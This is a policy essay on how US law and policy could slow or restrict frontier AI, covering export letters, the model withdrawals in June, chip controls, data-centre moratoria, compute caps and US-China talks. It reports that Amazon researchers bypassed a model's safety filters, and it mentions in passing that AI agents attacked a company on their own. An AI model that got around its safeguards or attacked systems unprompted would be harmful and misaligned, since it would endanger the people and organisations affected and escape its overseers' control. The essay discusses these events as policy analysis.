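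Crowell & Moring's *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime of Frontier AI Models* describes President Donald Trump's order as the furthest the federal government has gone into the AI market. President Joe Biden's order of October 2023 required developers of the largest models to notify the government before training and share their safety test results, but it did not ask for the models themselves. Trump's order does ask for the models, but participation is voluntary.

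Under section 3(c), nothing in the review scheme authorises a mandatory licence for developing or releasing a model. But this limit applies only to section 3, and section 5 preserves agencies' existing powers under other laws. Ten days later the Commerce Department used one of those powers to impose a licence.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share one underlying model, but Fable 5 went on general sale with filters against dangerous hacking requests, while Mythos 5, with fewer filters, went only to selected partners for defensive work. At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring a licence before any foreign national, including its own employees, could use either model in the United States or abroad. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so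 it turned both models off for everyone that night.

Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, had found a way past Fable 5's filters. David Sacks said the government had asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic had refused. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), he said the flaw made a cyber weapon operable. Anthropic gave a different account in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), saying that the letter did not explain the concern and that the government offered only verbal evidence of a narrow problem.

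Anthropic later tested eight other models and reported that all of them could produce the same attack demonstration as Fable 5. Foreigners could use one of these models, Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot, regardless of what the Commerce Department ordered. Anthropic stood to benefit from this result, but it named the models, so others could repeat the comparison.

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. The department has often sent such letters to stop sales of chip technology to China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) called this letter's breadth unprecedented because it covered every foreign national. S&P Global (2026) reported from a House hearing in July that the department had issued the letter without review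 by any other agency. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls at the department, told the hearing that the law did not require a review.

Anthropic and the government settled the matter in under three weeks. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a new filter that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also refuses more harmless coding requests. The government allowed a group of American organisations to use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to important new models, quick warnings about serious ways around its filters, and staff and computing for joint research. It also promised to help develop a voluntary industry standard.

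### The delay of GPT-5.6

While Anthropic's models were offline, the administration asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6. OpenAI agreed on 26 June to a staggered release in which the government had to clear each customer first (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*). The reports mention no legal order. Altman told employees that this was "not our preferred long term model" (Axios, 2026, *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*).

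OpenAI set the general release for 9 July, after technical tests and talks with officials (Holmberg, 2026, *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay*). Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that a White House official denied OpenAI had received a "green light" and said it did not need one. But a week earlier, Lutnick had written that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", as quoted by CyberScoop.

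OpenAI was probably free to refuse, but the Commerce Department had just taken the best models of a competitor, Anthropic, off the market within hours. That may not fully explain why OpenAI didn't refuse, because a source told Axios that it had begun discussing the release with the administration before Anthropic's models went offline.

In July, Representative Ami Bera, a California Democrat, asked Kessler whether the government could compel the next developer to come forward. Kessler answered that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the June order. Companies therefore have a reason to take part in the voluntary review, even though the order contains no penalty.

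The two interventions kept Fable 5 off the market for 19 days and delayed GPT-5.6's general release by about two weeks. Neither required anyone to stop training, though the letter to Anthropic may have hindered research there. Rozenshtein pointed out that a control on model weights could shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the flaw.

### What existing powers can reach

| Power | Foreign access | Release at home | Training at home |
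|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act: priority orders | Little | Doubtful | Indirectly, by taking computing capacity for defence work |
| Defense Production Act: demands for information | Reports only | Reports only | Reports only |
| Emergency economic powers | Yes, except for "informational materials" | Little | Little |
| Export rules | Weights, yes; use over the internet, disputed | As a side effect | By shutting out foreign staff |
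| Government purchasing | Little | Models the government buys | Through contract terms |

Congress passed the Defense Production Act so that industry would produce what the armed forces needed. Title I allows the president to put defence contracts ahead of other orders and to allocate materials, services and facilities, if he considers it necessary or appropriate for national defence. To control how a material is distributed among civilians, he must also find that it is scarce and essential to defence, and that he cannot otherwise meet defence needs without seriously disrupting the market.

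Those conditions fit chips better than models, which a company can copy at almost no cost. A president could order data centres to run military work first, which would leave less capacity for training. But if the real purpose was to slow AI, a developer could argue that the president had used a law about production to prevent it. Using section 708 for a joint slowdown has the same weakness.

Title VII of the Defense Production Act lets the president demand the information he needs to administer the law. *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023), an order issued by Biden, used this power to require reports on training runs above 10^26 FLOP. Trump rescinded the order in January 2025, before any court ruled on whether the Act authorized it. A developer could argue that the power exists to help the government buy and plan for defence,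 not to supervise a civilian industry. The maximum penalty is also small, at $10,000 and a year in prison.

A reporting order would let the government learn which large training runs are under way, which it cannot reliably do today, but the order could not stop them. Both titles expire unless Congress periodically renews them.

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977 is the law behind most American sanctions. It lets the president block dealings in property in which a foreigner has an interest, after declaring a national emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes at least largely from abroad. The law could be used against a Chinese customer of an American model, but it is poorly suited to restricting an American company that trains its own model in the United States.

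IEEPA also prohibits the president from restricting "informational materials". In 2020 federal judges blocked Trump's attempt to ban TikTok, partly because of that exception. A model that answers in text might fall under the exception too. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* describes IEEPA as an even weaker basis for the Anthropic letter than export law. The Supreme Court also read IEEPA narrowly in February 2026, when it held that the law does not allow the president to impose tariffs.

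The government can use export rules without the president declaring an emergency. The letter to Anthropic cited a rule about military intelligence in certain countries, including China and Russia, and a provision for temporary controls on emerging technology essential to national security. Harvard Law Review found it odd that a rule about particular countries was used to support a ban on all foreigners, and noted that the letter did not explain what military use the models would serve.

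Weights are the easiest part of a model to control, because they are the technology itself. The government treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. But Anthropic's customers never receive the weights, because they only send questions to its servers and get answers back. The Commerce Department has said in the past that potential access to a technology does not count as receiving it, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside the rules. In January the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote use of controlled technology, which would have had little purpose if the controls already covered it.

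The department's best reply is that a foreign laboratory can copy some of a model's abilities by collecting enough of its answers, a process called distillation. But a skilled engineer can similarly reconstruct a program's source code from the version that customers run, and the rules on exports to foreigners inside the United States do not cover that version. It is difficult to see why a court would treat a model's answers more strictly. Rozenshtein suggested a narrower argument, that particular answers might count as controlled technology if they contained what someone needed to build a cyber weapon. That argument would justify blocking those answers, but it would justify banning all foreign use only if Anthropic's filters did not work.

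The company Legion Legaltech challenged the directive in a Washington court on 23 June. Such suits are hard to win because Congress exempted export controls from most ordinary court review, leaving challengers to argue that officials exceeded the statute or violated the Constitution. A developer may also prefer to negotiate, since deliberately breaking the controls is punishable by up to 20 years in prison. The controls generally do not cover published weights, because they exempt software that anyone can download.

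As a buyer, the government can require tests or safety reports in its contracts without declaring an emergency, but courts expect the terms to have a real connection with purchasing. In 2021 and 2022, courts blocked President Biden's rule that federal contractors' employees be vaccinated against Covid-19, on the grounds that he was using his purchasing authority to set public health policy.

The Pentagon has also used purchasing to punish a developer. Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the government put it on a national security blacklist, as Dawn (2026) reported. The law on such blacklisting is meant for suppliers that an adversary might use for sabotage. Losing federal business would hurt most developers, but their private sales are far larger.

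Purchasing rules can even work against restraint. Trump's military AI memorandum, issued a few days after the June order, requires vendors to get official approval before disabling or changing a system that American forces depend on, according to The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster, protect models from China*. A developer that found a dangerous fault in such a system might have to ask permission before switching it off.

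### Could a president pause the whole industry?

Nuala O'Connor, an expert on technology governance, told Newsweek it was "uncertain whether there is a legal mechanism" for an industry-wide federal pause. She expected narrower restraints, such as stronger export controls and product liability, under which companies pay for harm their products cause.

Her doubt seems justified, because none of these powers lets an official simply order an American company to stop training in the United States. A president who issued the order anyway would face the precedent of *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952). President Harry Truman had seized the country's steel mills during the Korean War to prevent a strike, and the Supreme Court ruled that he could not do so without authority from Congress or the Constitution. A president would still need that authority in an AI emergency, even if it were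 more dangerous than a steel strike.

The closest substitute would be to send every frontier developer a letter like Anthropic's on the same day. If none of them could check users' nationality, they might all have to withdraw their newest models. But they could keep training models with staff who are American citizens or permanent residents. They could also resume sales to Americans once they had started verifying customers' identity, so the method would probably work less well each time it was used.

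### Fast action without published rules

The main argument for relying on existing powers is speed. The Commerce Department acted three days after Fable 5 went on sale, and both models were offline within hours. Congress could not have passed a bill that quickly. Officials can also respond to dangers that legislators did not foresee, and end a restriction once the company has fixed the problem.

Acting quickly is less valuable if officials have the wrong facts. Kessler said the department's own assessment, rather than a phone call, had led to the letter, and pointed to CAISI as the body that does such assessments. But Anthropic later reported that CAISI's researchers had tested the old and new filters and found both extraordinarily strong. If the old filters were that strong, it is harder to understand why there was an emergency. The government has not published the evidence that would settle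 the question.

The secrecy also makes favouritism difficult to rule out, because a company cannot show that officials treated it unfairly if nobody knows the standard. Officials reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar hacking abilities, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to expel Anthropic. Just Security noted that the earlier blacklisting had led some people to suspect deliberate targeting. That suspicion may be wrong, since the administration also restrained OpenAI, with which it had better relations.

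Anthropic wanted any power to block models to follow a public process set by statute. It argued that the standard used against Fable 5 would stop nearly all new releases if officials applied it to everyone. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, complained that private letters to individual companies were replacing rules that applied to all of them. Kessler told another member that more regulation did not mean more security.

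The government could repair some of these faults without a new statute. Anthropic has proposed scoring each method of bypassing a model's filters by how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a weapon and how easily others could find it. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would score close to zero on added ability. The government should not simply adopt a developer's scale, but it could publish its own and explain when a score would lead to a letter.

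A new order could still revoke published criteria. Biden's reporting rule lasted less than 15 months. In May 2025 the Trump administration said it would rescind his controls on exporting model weights, which had been public for four months. Thirteen months later, it was restricting access to a model under export law. A developer planning a training run for 2028 can't know what a president will require by then. That uncertainty weakens the incentive to invest in safety work that depends on a particular rule.

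### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced on 19 September that he would create an "AI force" and appoint an "AI czar". He promised not to "hinder or stifle" the industry and said the government could use its existing criminal and civil laws to look for wrongdoing (The News International, *Trump’s ‘AI force’ and ‘AI Czar’ roles explained*, 2026). The June order had already directed prosecutors to prioritize cases against people who use AI for hacking. But criminal law mostly applies after the harm is done, and hacking laws generally require proof that a person meant to break in, which would be difficult to get when AI agents attack a company on their own, as OpenAI's did in July.

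In early October Trump gave the job to Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, who was previously a federal prosecutor and chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission. Trump calls the group the Super Intelligence Force because he prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence". Its other members include Andrew Ferguson of the FTC, Pentagon technology chief Emil Michael and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. It reports to Trump and his chief of staff, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) describes Ferguson as co-leading the group with Clayton. This may matter to the developers because Ferguson was suspicious of their request for an antitrust exemption.

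The force coordinates agencies and consults companies, consumer groups and religious organisations. Trump's announcement gave it no power to block a model or order a pause, though its members can use their own agencies' powers. The Commerce Department, which stopped Fable 5, was not among the agencies named in the first reports. So far the force's main visible work has been the timetable for the voluntary accord.

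Clayton said the group had 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities and on what the federal government should be responsible for, according to Political Wire's *New AI Czar Unveils Goals* (2026). The report is therefore due around the end of January 2027, as are the accord's minimum standards. It could recommend that the government publish its criteria for restricting a model, give the company a right to reply and decide by a set deadline. The Commerce Department could adopt all three measures for its export letters without waiting for Congress.

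## Limits on chips and data centres

A government can control AI chips more easily than algorithms because chips have to be manufactured, and very few companies can make the best ones. Nvidia and a handful of other American companies design most of these chips. TSMC makes most of them in Taiwan, using lithography machines that print circuits onto silicon. Only the Dutch company ASML builds the most advanced of these machines. Officials who control any of these steps can keep chips from a developer without judging how dangerous its models are.

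Speaking for Anthropic, Chhabra (2025) told a Senate subcommittee in *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* that chips and chipmaking tools were the "most significant, controllable factor" that could let China catch up. He said the best American chips were about four times as capable as China's best, and that output of American-designed chips was perhaps a hundred times China's. Anthropic benefits if its Chinese competitors have fewer chips, but Chhabra took these figures from Commerce Department officials.

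Large data centres are also hard to hide. Continuations' *Slowing Down the Race to Superintelligence*, a blog post proposing a limit on new ones, notes that the biggest sites are visible from space and give off a lot of heat. They also need a grid connection or their own power plant, so utilities and local officials usually know about them long before they open. But nobody can see from outside whether the chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions.

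### From chips to FLOP

An H100, the Nvidia chip that developers used for many of the large models of 2023 and 2024, can do about 10^15 operations a second. In practice chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so a training run might get 40% of that. A hundred days is 8.64 million seconds, so one chip contributes

10^15 × 0.4 × 8.64 × 10^6 ≈ 3.5 × 10^21 FLOP.

A training run of 10^26 FLOP, the threshold in the three state laws, takes about 29,000 chips running for 100 days. The table assumes that each chip needs 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of power for the server and cooling, and rents for $2 an hour.

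| Training compute | H100s needed for 100 days | Power | Rent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 290 | 0.4 MW | $1.4 million |
| 10^25 FLOP | 2,900 | 4 MW | $14 million |
| 10^26 FLOP | 29,000 | 40 MW | $140 million |
| 10^27 FLOP | 290,000 | 400 MW | $1.4 billion |

A high cap is much easier to police than a low one. Few organisations can assemble 29,000 chips, and a regulator could keep a list of those that can. But 290 chips need only 37 ordinary AI servers, which would fit in one room and use roughly as much power as a large supermarket. A cap at 10^24 FLOP would therefore mean monitoring thousands of universities and companies, most of them doing nothing dangerous.

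A developer could also use fewer chips for longer. With 7,250 H100s, a run of 10^26 FLOP would take 400 days, by which time competitors would probably have moved ahead. Newer chips make evasion easier because a developer needs fewer of them. Nvidia's Blackwell chips are at least twice as fast as the H100, so fewer than 15,000 could finish the same run in 100 days.

### What the United States lets China buy

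The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. The Trump administration partly relaxed the rules in January 2026, when the Commerce Department agreed to consider licences for Nvidia's H200 case by case instead of presuming refusal. It still barred sales of Blackwell chips, which are a generation newer. Amodei said that selling the H200 was "a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea", according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is ‘Crazy’* (2026).

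The H200 calculates about as fast as the H100 but has more memory, so roughly 29,000 of them could also complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in 100 days. So far, the easing has affected the Chinese market less than Amodei feared. Faisal (2026) reported in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that Nvidia has stopped selling the licensed H200s and has told investors to expect no revenue from China, although less advanced chips still brought in $2.4 billion there last quarter.

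### The chip provisions in the defence bill

Members of Congress have tried two years in a row to tighten these rules through the annual defence bill. The Senate's 2025 version included the GAIN AI Act, which would have made chipmakers offer their advanced chips to American buyers before selling them to China. Nvidia lobbied against it with White House support, and negotiators removed it from the final bill.

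The 2026 attempt has gone further. In July, members moved to add three chip measures to the defense bill, and Beijing called the curbs a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). A week later, the House passed its own version of the whole bill by 216 votes to 212 (Williams, 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*). Leaders of both chambers later agreed to include the chip measures, and Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval they needed on 3 December.

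The negotiated text is the US House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), dated 8 December. Shepardson and Freifeld (2026) reported that day in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* that all three measures had survived in some form. The House could vote within days, but the Senate and Trump must also approve the bill.

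The AI OVERWATCH Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for 18 months and give Congress 30 days to block a licence for other advanced chips. The power to block licences may be weaker than it sounds. Congress has a similar power over arms sales, but the president can veto its objections, and it has never stopped a sale that way. The 18-month ban would apply without Congress having to object to each sale.

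The Chip Security Act would require businesses to track the advanced chips they ship abroad. The MATCH Act would press allies, chiefly the Netherlands and Japan, to match American restrictions on selling chipmaking equipment to China. Faisal reported that the allies would have 150 days to do so.

Negotiators weakened the MATCH Act. An earlier draft banned servicing restricted machines in China, but the new text would let ASML do so with American permission. Chris McGuire, who worked on the National Security Council under President Biden, told Shepardson and Freifeld that the new text would still ban the use of US technology in several critical tools that China can currently buy. ASML expects about 20% of its revenue this year to come from China, so the Dutch government has a reason to resist.

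Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, now supports the legislation. This has irritated Senator Jim Banks, who championed both the GAIN AI Act and the OVERWATCH Act. At a hearing on 3 December, Banks reminded Huang that Nvidia had spent $5 million lobbying against the earlier measure. Huang said he did not recall the comment Banks was asking about.

### Smuggled and rented chips

Huang acknowledged at the same hearing that smugglers are getting computers with Nvidia chips into China. Nobody has a reliable count, but in 2025 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research group, estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand advanced chips into China during 2024. Its middle estimate was 140,000, enough for nearly five runs of 10^26 FLOP at once if somebody could gather them all in suitable data centres. Smuggled chips are probably more scattered than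 that, and their owners can't ask Nvidia to repair them.

Chinese companies can also rent chips in another country instead of smuggling them. The hardware never enters China, and American export rules have generally not covered cloud computing. By the arithmetic above, renting enough H100s for a 10^26 run would cost about $140 million. According to McGuire, the defence bill would make the department require a licence for remote access to AI chips. Enforcement would depend on data-centre owners knowing who their customers are, but a Chinese developer could rent through a company registered in Singapore or Dubai.

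Location checks could help against chip smuggling. In one method, a server at a known place sends a chip a question, and the chip answers using a secret key that identifies it. Signals cannot travel faster than light, about 300 kilometres per millisecond, so if the question and answer take at most 2 milliseconds in total, the chip is at most 300 kilometres away. A chip in Shanghai, about 3,800 kilometres from Singapore, would take at least 25 milliseconds to answer a server there.

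A slow answer proves much less, because network congestion might have caused the delay. An owner can also unplug a chip, and the authorities then learn that it is missing but not where it went. The Chip Security Act allows simpler approaches, such as regular checks of a company's inventory.

Faisal reported that on 30 November Nvidia announced that "neoclouds" outside the United States, companies that mainly rent out AI chips, would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software. The software can track chips for US government audits, but someone who controls the computer may be able to tamper with it. A check built into the chip would be more secure, but it would take longer to introduce and would not cover the millions of chips already sold.

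Neither kind of check shows who is renting a chip or what it is computing. If a Chinese company rents a cluster in Malaysia, the location data can correctly show that every chip is in Malaysia.

### Whom export controls slow down

Export controls slow Chinese developers but leave American ones free to continue. They may even speed up American developers, because chipmakers cannot always meet demand and chips that Nvidia is barred from selling in China can go to American buyers instead. The GAIN AI Act would have guaranteed this by giving those buyers priority.

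Tighter controls on chips for China could still help the United States slow down later. A government can more easily accept a one-year delay if it believes its companies are two years ahead rather than two months. Amodei's plan takes this approach, combining tighter chip controls with slower progress at home. But the defence bill would not require American developers to use the extra lead for safety work.

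The chip figures may also overstate the lead. Chhabra accused Chinese laboratories of staying close behind by distilling American models, which requires much less compute than making the same discoveries independently. In Anthropic's tests, Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 reproduced Fable 5's attack demonstration despite the chip controls.

Critics add that the controls encourage China to build its own chip industry. Chhabra answered that Beijing is trying to do this anyway and would buy American chips only until it no longer needed them. He is probably right about Beijing's intentions, but a ban also gives Chinese chipmakers guaranteed customers, which they might not have if developers could buy better chips from Nvidia. Restrictions on chipmaking machines are therefore the more durable part of the policy. A lithography machine is harder to smuggle than a server because it is the size of a bus and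 needs regular servicing from its maker.

### Moratoria on data centres

Unlike export controls, a moratorium on data centres would restrict American developers directly. Several states and many local governments have tried one in 2026, mostly because of electricity bills, water and noise.

| Measure | What it would stop | Length | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York executive order | New permits for data centres above 50 MW | Up to a year | In force since 14 July |
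| New York bill | New data-centre permits | 12 months | Passed in June, unsigned |
| Maine bill | New data centres above 20 MW | 18 months | Vetoed in April |
| AI Data Center Moratorium Act | New AI data centres nationwide | Until Congress passes AI safeguards | Introduced in both chambers |

New York has the only statewide moratorium on data centres, which Governor Kathy Hochul ordered in July. She told the state's Department of Public Service to grant no permits for large data centres while it studies their effects. The order halted $10 billion of development, according to Bisnow's *N.Y. Governor Signs First Statewide Data Center Moratorium, Halting $10B Of Development* (2026). It is narrower than the legislature's own bill. That bill, a 12-month freeze on permits, passed in June, as Dalban (2026) reported in *New York State Gets One Step Closer to a Data Center Moratorium*. It had still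 not reached Hochul's desk in early December, according to Dalban (2026), in *New York Lawmakers Say the State’s Data Center Moratorium Doesn’t Go Far Enough*.

The order does not mention dangerous models, and its conditions for restarting are unrelated to them. Brown (2026) reported in *New York governor orders first statewide data center moratorium* that the department will consider making data centres "either pay more for their energy or supply their own". A developer that agreed to pay more could then build as before.

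A site just below the 50-megawatt threshold could still power about 36,000 H100s, enough to finish a training run of 10^26 FLOP in 81 days. Maine's proposed 20-megawatt threshold would have allowed about 14,000 chips, which could finish the same run in around 200 days. These thresholds make sense if the aim is to protect the grid, but they would not prevent a small frontier training run.

Maine's legislature approved its 18-month pause in the spring. Governor Janet Mills vetoed it because lawmakers would not exempt a redevelopment project in the town of Jay, and they failed to override the veto. The state did abolish its tax incentives for data centres. *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics* (Data Center Watch, 2026) counted fourteen state legislatures with bills to restrict new sites and noted that towns and counties had adopted most of the restrictions in force.

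Local opposition does stop data centre projects, but the computing usually goes somewhere else. Data Center Watch, which tracks this opposition, counted $18 billion of projects blocked and another $46 billion delayed between May 2024 and March 2025. In September 2025 Google withdrew a plan for a site in Indianapolis shortly before a council vote. Microsoft dropped one in Caledonia, Wisconsin, the following month, but said it would look for another site in the region. When Tucson's council rejected a large project in August 2025, the developer kept pursuing a plan to build it outside the city limits. Companies can train models almost anywhere with power and a fast connection, so one that New York turns away loses time on that project but can build in Texas.

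A national moratorium would remove that option. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill for one in early 2026. The moratorium would last until Congress enacts legislation that "safeguards the public from the dangers of artificial intelligence", as quoted in the Times Republican's *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium* (2026). This would put pressure on the industry to accept such legislation. But the wording does not specify which law would be enough, so Congress could end the moratorium with a weak one.

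The bill's supporters will have more influence from January. Jim McGovern of Massachusetts, who spoke in favour of it in November, is the senior Democrat on the House Rules Committee, which controls how most bills reach the floor. *Congress: No New Data Centers!*, a Food & Water Watch campaign page, also lists Frank Pallone, the senior Democrat on the Energy and Commerce Committee, as a supporter of a national moratorium. They could get the bill a hearing and perhaps a vote, but it would face the Senate filibuster and a president who has promoted more data centres.

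Local politics may be moving faster than Congress. Data Center Watch reported that candidates in several states blamed their election losses on their support for unpopular data centres. Their explanations are weak evidence of why they lost, but other politicians may act on them.

A breach would be easy to detect, since nobody can build a large data centre secretly in an American suburb. Defining what counts as a new site would be harder. In 2024 xAI installed 100,000 H100s in a former appliance factory in Memphis in about four months. A law that covered only new buildings might have missed these chips, which can finish a training run of 10^26 FLOP in 29 days.

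### Why a compute cap loses force

A cap on training compute loosens as training becomes more efficient, however well it is enforced. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimates, from more than 200 results from 2012 to 2023, that the compute needed to train a model to predict text equally well halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. At that rate, training becomes about 2.8 times as efficient each year.

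The rate may have risen since. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025), Amodei guessed that it was about four times a year. Anthropic's speed tests of Claude suggest that AI is now raising it, but the tests used a small training program and did not measure the rate for the whole field.

If the computation needed for a given ability falls by a factor of 2.8 each year, an ability that takes 10^26 FLOP today would take 10^24 after about four and a half years. At a factor of four, the same drop would take a little over three years. A job that needs 29,000 chips today would then need 290, even if chips did not improve. A regulator that wanted to keep the ability rare would have to lower the cap repeatedly, into the range where it is hardest to enforce.

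Small developers may gain less than these averages imply. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) re-examined the same period and found that the largest efficiency gains depended on scale. Most came from the switch to the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, whose advantage grows with the size of the training run. Efficiency for small models had improved much more slowly than previously estimated. If that pattern continues, a cap would remain useful for longer, because a developer with a few hundred chips would not benefit from every discovery made with a few hundred thousand.

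Developers can also improve a model after its main training run. *AI Capabilities Can Be Significantly Improved Without Expensive Retraining* (Davidson et al., 2023) examined techniques such as teaching a model to use tools or to check its own answers. Most improved performance on the relevant tests as much as a fivefold increase in training compute would have, and some as much as a twentyfold increase. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. A model trained just under a 10^26 cap could therefore perform some tasks as well as one trained with several times as much compute.

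A cap can count additional training, as the three state laws do, but it is harder to count the compute a finished model uses when it runs. Developers can get better answers by letting a model reason for longer, or by running many copies and choosing the best result. Neither is training, so a training cap would not limit them.

The chips used to train a model can also run many copies of it. If a model uses 100 billion of its parameters to produce each token (a word or piece of a word), each token takes about 2 × 10^11 operations. At only 10% of their top speed, the 29,000 chips that trained the model could produce about 14.5 million tokens a second, enough to run 290,000 copies at once at 50 tokens a second each. A developer could set these copies to work on AI research without starting a training run above the cap. A training cap alone would therefore miss much of what the signers of "Pacing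 the Frontier" wanted to be able to slow.

A limit on a developer's total compute would cover both training and use. It would also restrict ordinary sales, because developers use the same chips to serve customers. Companies would therefore fight it much harder than a limit on training alone.

### How much time a building freeze would buy

Continuations proposes that the United States and China jointly limit the gigawatts of data centre capacity they add, which comes close to a limit on total compute. It argues that self-improving AI will need huge amounts of new capacity, so even a crude limit would cause a significant delay. However, existing data centres would keep running, and developers would keep improving what runs in them.

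A rough calculation shows how these effects combine. Suppose that the power available for frontier AI would otherwise double each year, that new chips do 1.4 times as much work per watt each year, and that algorithms improve 2.8 times a year. The first two rates are close to estimates by Epoch AI, a research group, for the power of frontier training runs and the efficiency of leading chips. Together, useful compute grows

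2 × 1.4 × 2.8 ≈ 7.8 times a year.

If the United States stopped issuing permits but let companies finish the sites they had already started, power would still double in the first year and then stay level. After three years, developers would have a quarter of the power they would otherwise have had. At a growth rate of 7.8 times a year, a factor of four takes about eight months, so the three-year freeze would delay developers by about eight months. Each further year of the freeze would add about four months to the delay.

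If a stricter freeze also stopped construction already under way, the delay after three years would be about a year. If it also barred companies from putting newer chips into existing data centres, the delay would be about a year and a half. A shortage of computing power might also slow algorithmic research, which needs chips for experiments. Under the milder freeze, if the yearly gain from algorithms fell from 2.8 times to 2 times in the second and third years, the total delay would rise from eight months to about a year.

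The calculation assumes that better algorithms and more chips are interchangeable, which is only partly true, and that companies replace their old chips quickly. It also leaves out the possibility that developers, who use many of their chips to serve customers, could move some of them to training. Service would become slower or more expensive, but the delay for the most advanced models could then be shorter than the delay for the industry as a whole.

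Even eight months of delay would be useful if researchers were ready to use the time, but most of it would come in the second and third years. A freeze would do little to delay a model that a company could train next spring with the chips it already has.

A gigawatt limit would also affect China and the United States differently. Chhabra testified that China added more than 400 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024, over ten times as much as the United States, and keeps far more in reserve. China has too few good chips, while American developers have the chips but struggle to find power. An equal limit would therefore restrict American building plans first, but American developers would get more computing from each gigawatt because they have better chips.

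## An agreement between the United States and China

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent rejected a pause on the grounds that China would not join. His objection applies to almost anything that would slow American developers. It depends on the assumptions that China would continue while the Americans stopped, that Chinese developers are close enough to overtake them, and that a Chinese lead would be worse than the danger of continuing.

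Bessent has held the last of these views all year. In June he called China getting ahead America's biggest risk on AI (Seth, 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*), and in September he said "nothing else would matter" if China pulled away (*Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win*, 2026). Whether he is right depends largely on how likely a loss of control is, because a model that escapes its developer is dangerous whichever country built it. People who think a loss of control is very unlikely will fear China more, but anyone who puts the chance at one in ten has to consider that the winner of the race might lose everything too.

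### Would China refuse?

Nobody seems to have publicly tested whether China would agree to a slowdown, because the United States has not proposed one. Xi Jinping has publicly asked for more restraint than Trump has. At their White House summit on 24 September, Xi urged safeguards to keep AI under human control while Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026).

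China also has some rules of its own. Since August 2023, companies that offer chatbots to the Chinese public have had to pass a security assessment and register, although officials mostly look for political and other forbidden content. An amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, calls for stronger monitoring of AI risks, but neither measure limits training.

Xi's statements are weak evidence that he would accept a limit. A country can praise human control and still develop AI as fast as it can, and China, which is behind, has an interest in the United States slowing down. But that interest could also lead China to accept a verified freeze, since it would stop American companies from moving further ahead. China's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 concentrates on spreading AI through the economy, and much of that could continue with existing models during a freeze. Bessent's claim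 that China would refuse is a guess, though he may be right.

### How long the American lead would last

A team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) estimated that a pause by the United States alone might last about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*). Epoch AI compared model capabilities and found that Chinese models had lagged American ones by an average of about seven months since 2023. Both estimates predate the acceleration that Amodei described in the summer of 2026, so the gap may have changed.

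China might also need more than seven months to close a seven-month gap and take the lead, because following is easier than leading, partly thanks to distillation. Bessent told Congress that Chinese companies distil American closed models, as Revell (2026) reported in *Bessent says US needs more open-source AI models to compete with China*. If so, those companies would lose a source of progress when the Americans stopped releasing better models. The United States would therefore probably keep its lead through a three-month pause, but would almost certainly lose it during a pause of several years.

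Developers who publish their model weights would gain from a slowdown that did not apply to them. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) described Beijing courting other countries with open-source AI. If American companies held back their best models for a year, a bank in Brazil or Indonesia might build its systems on a free Chinese model and never switch to an American one. Some developers outside China, such as Mistral in France, would also benefit.

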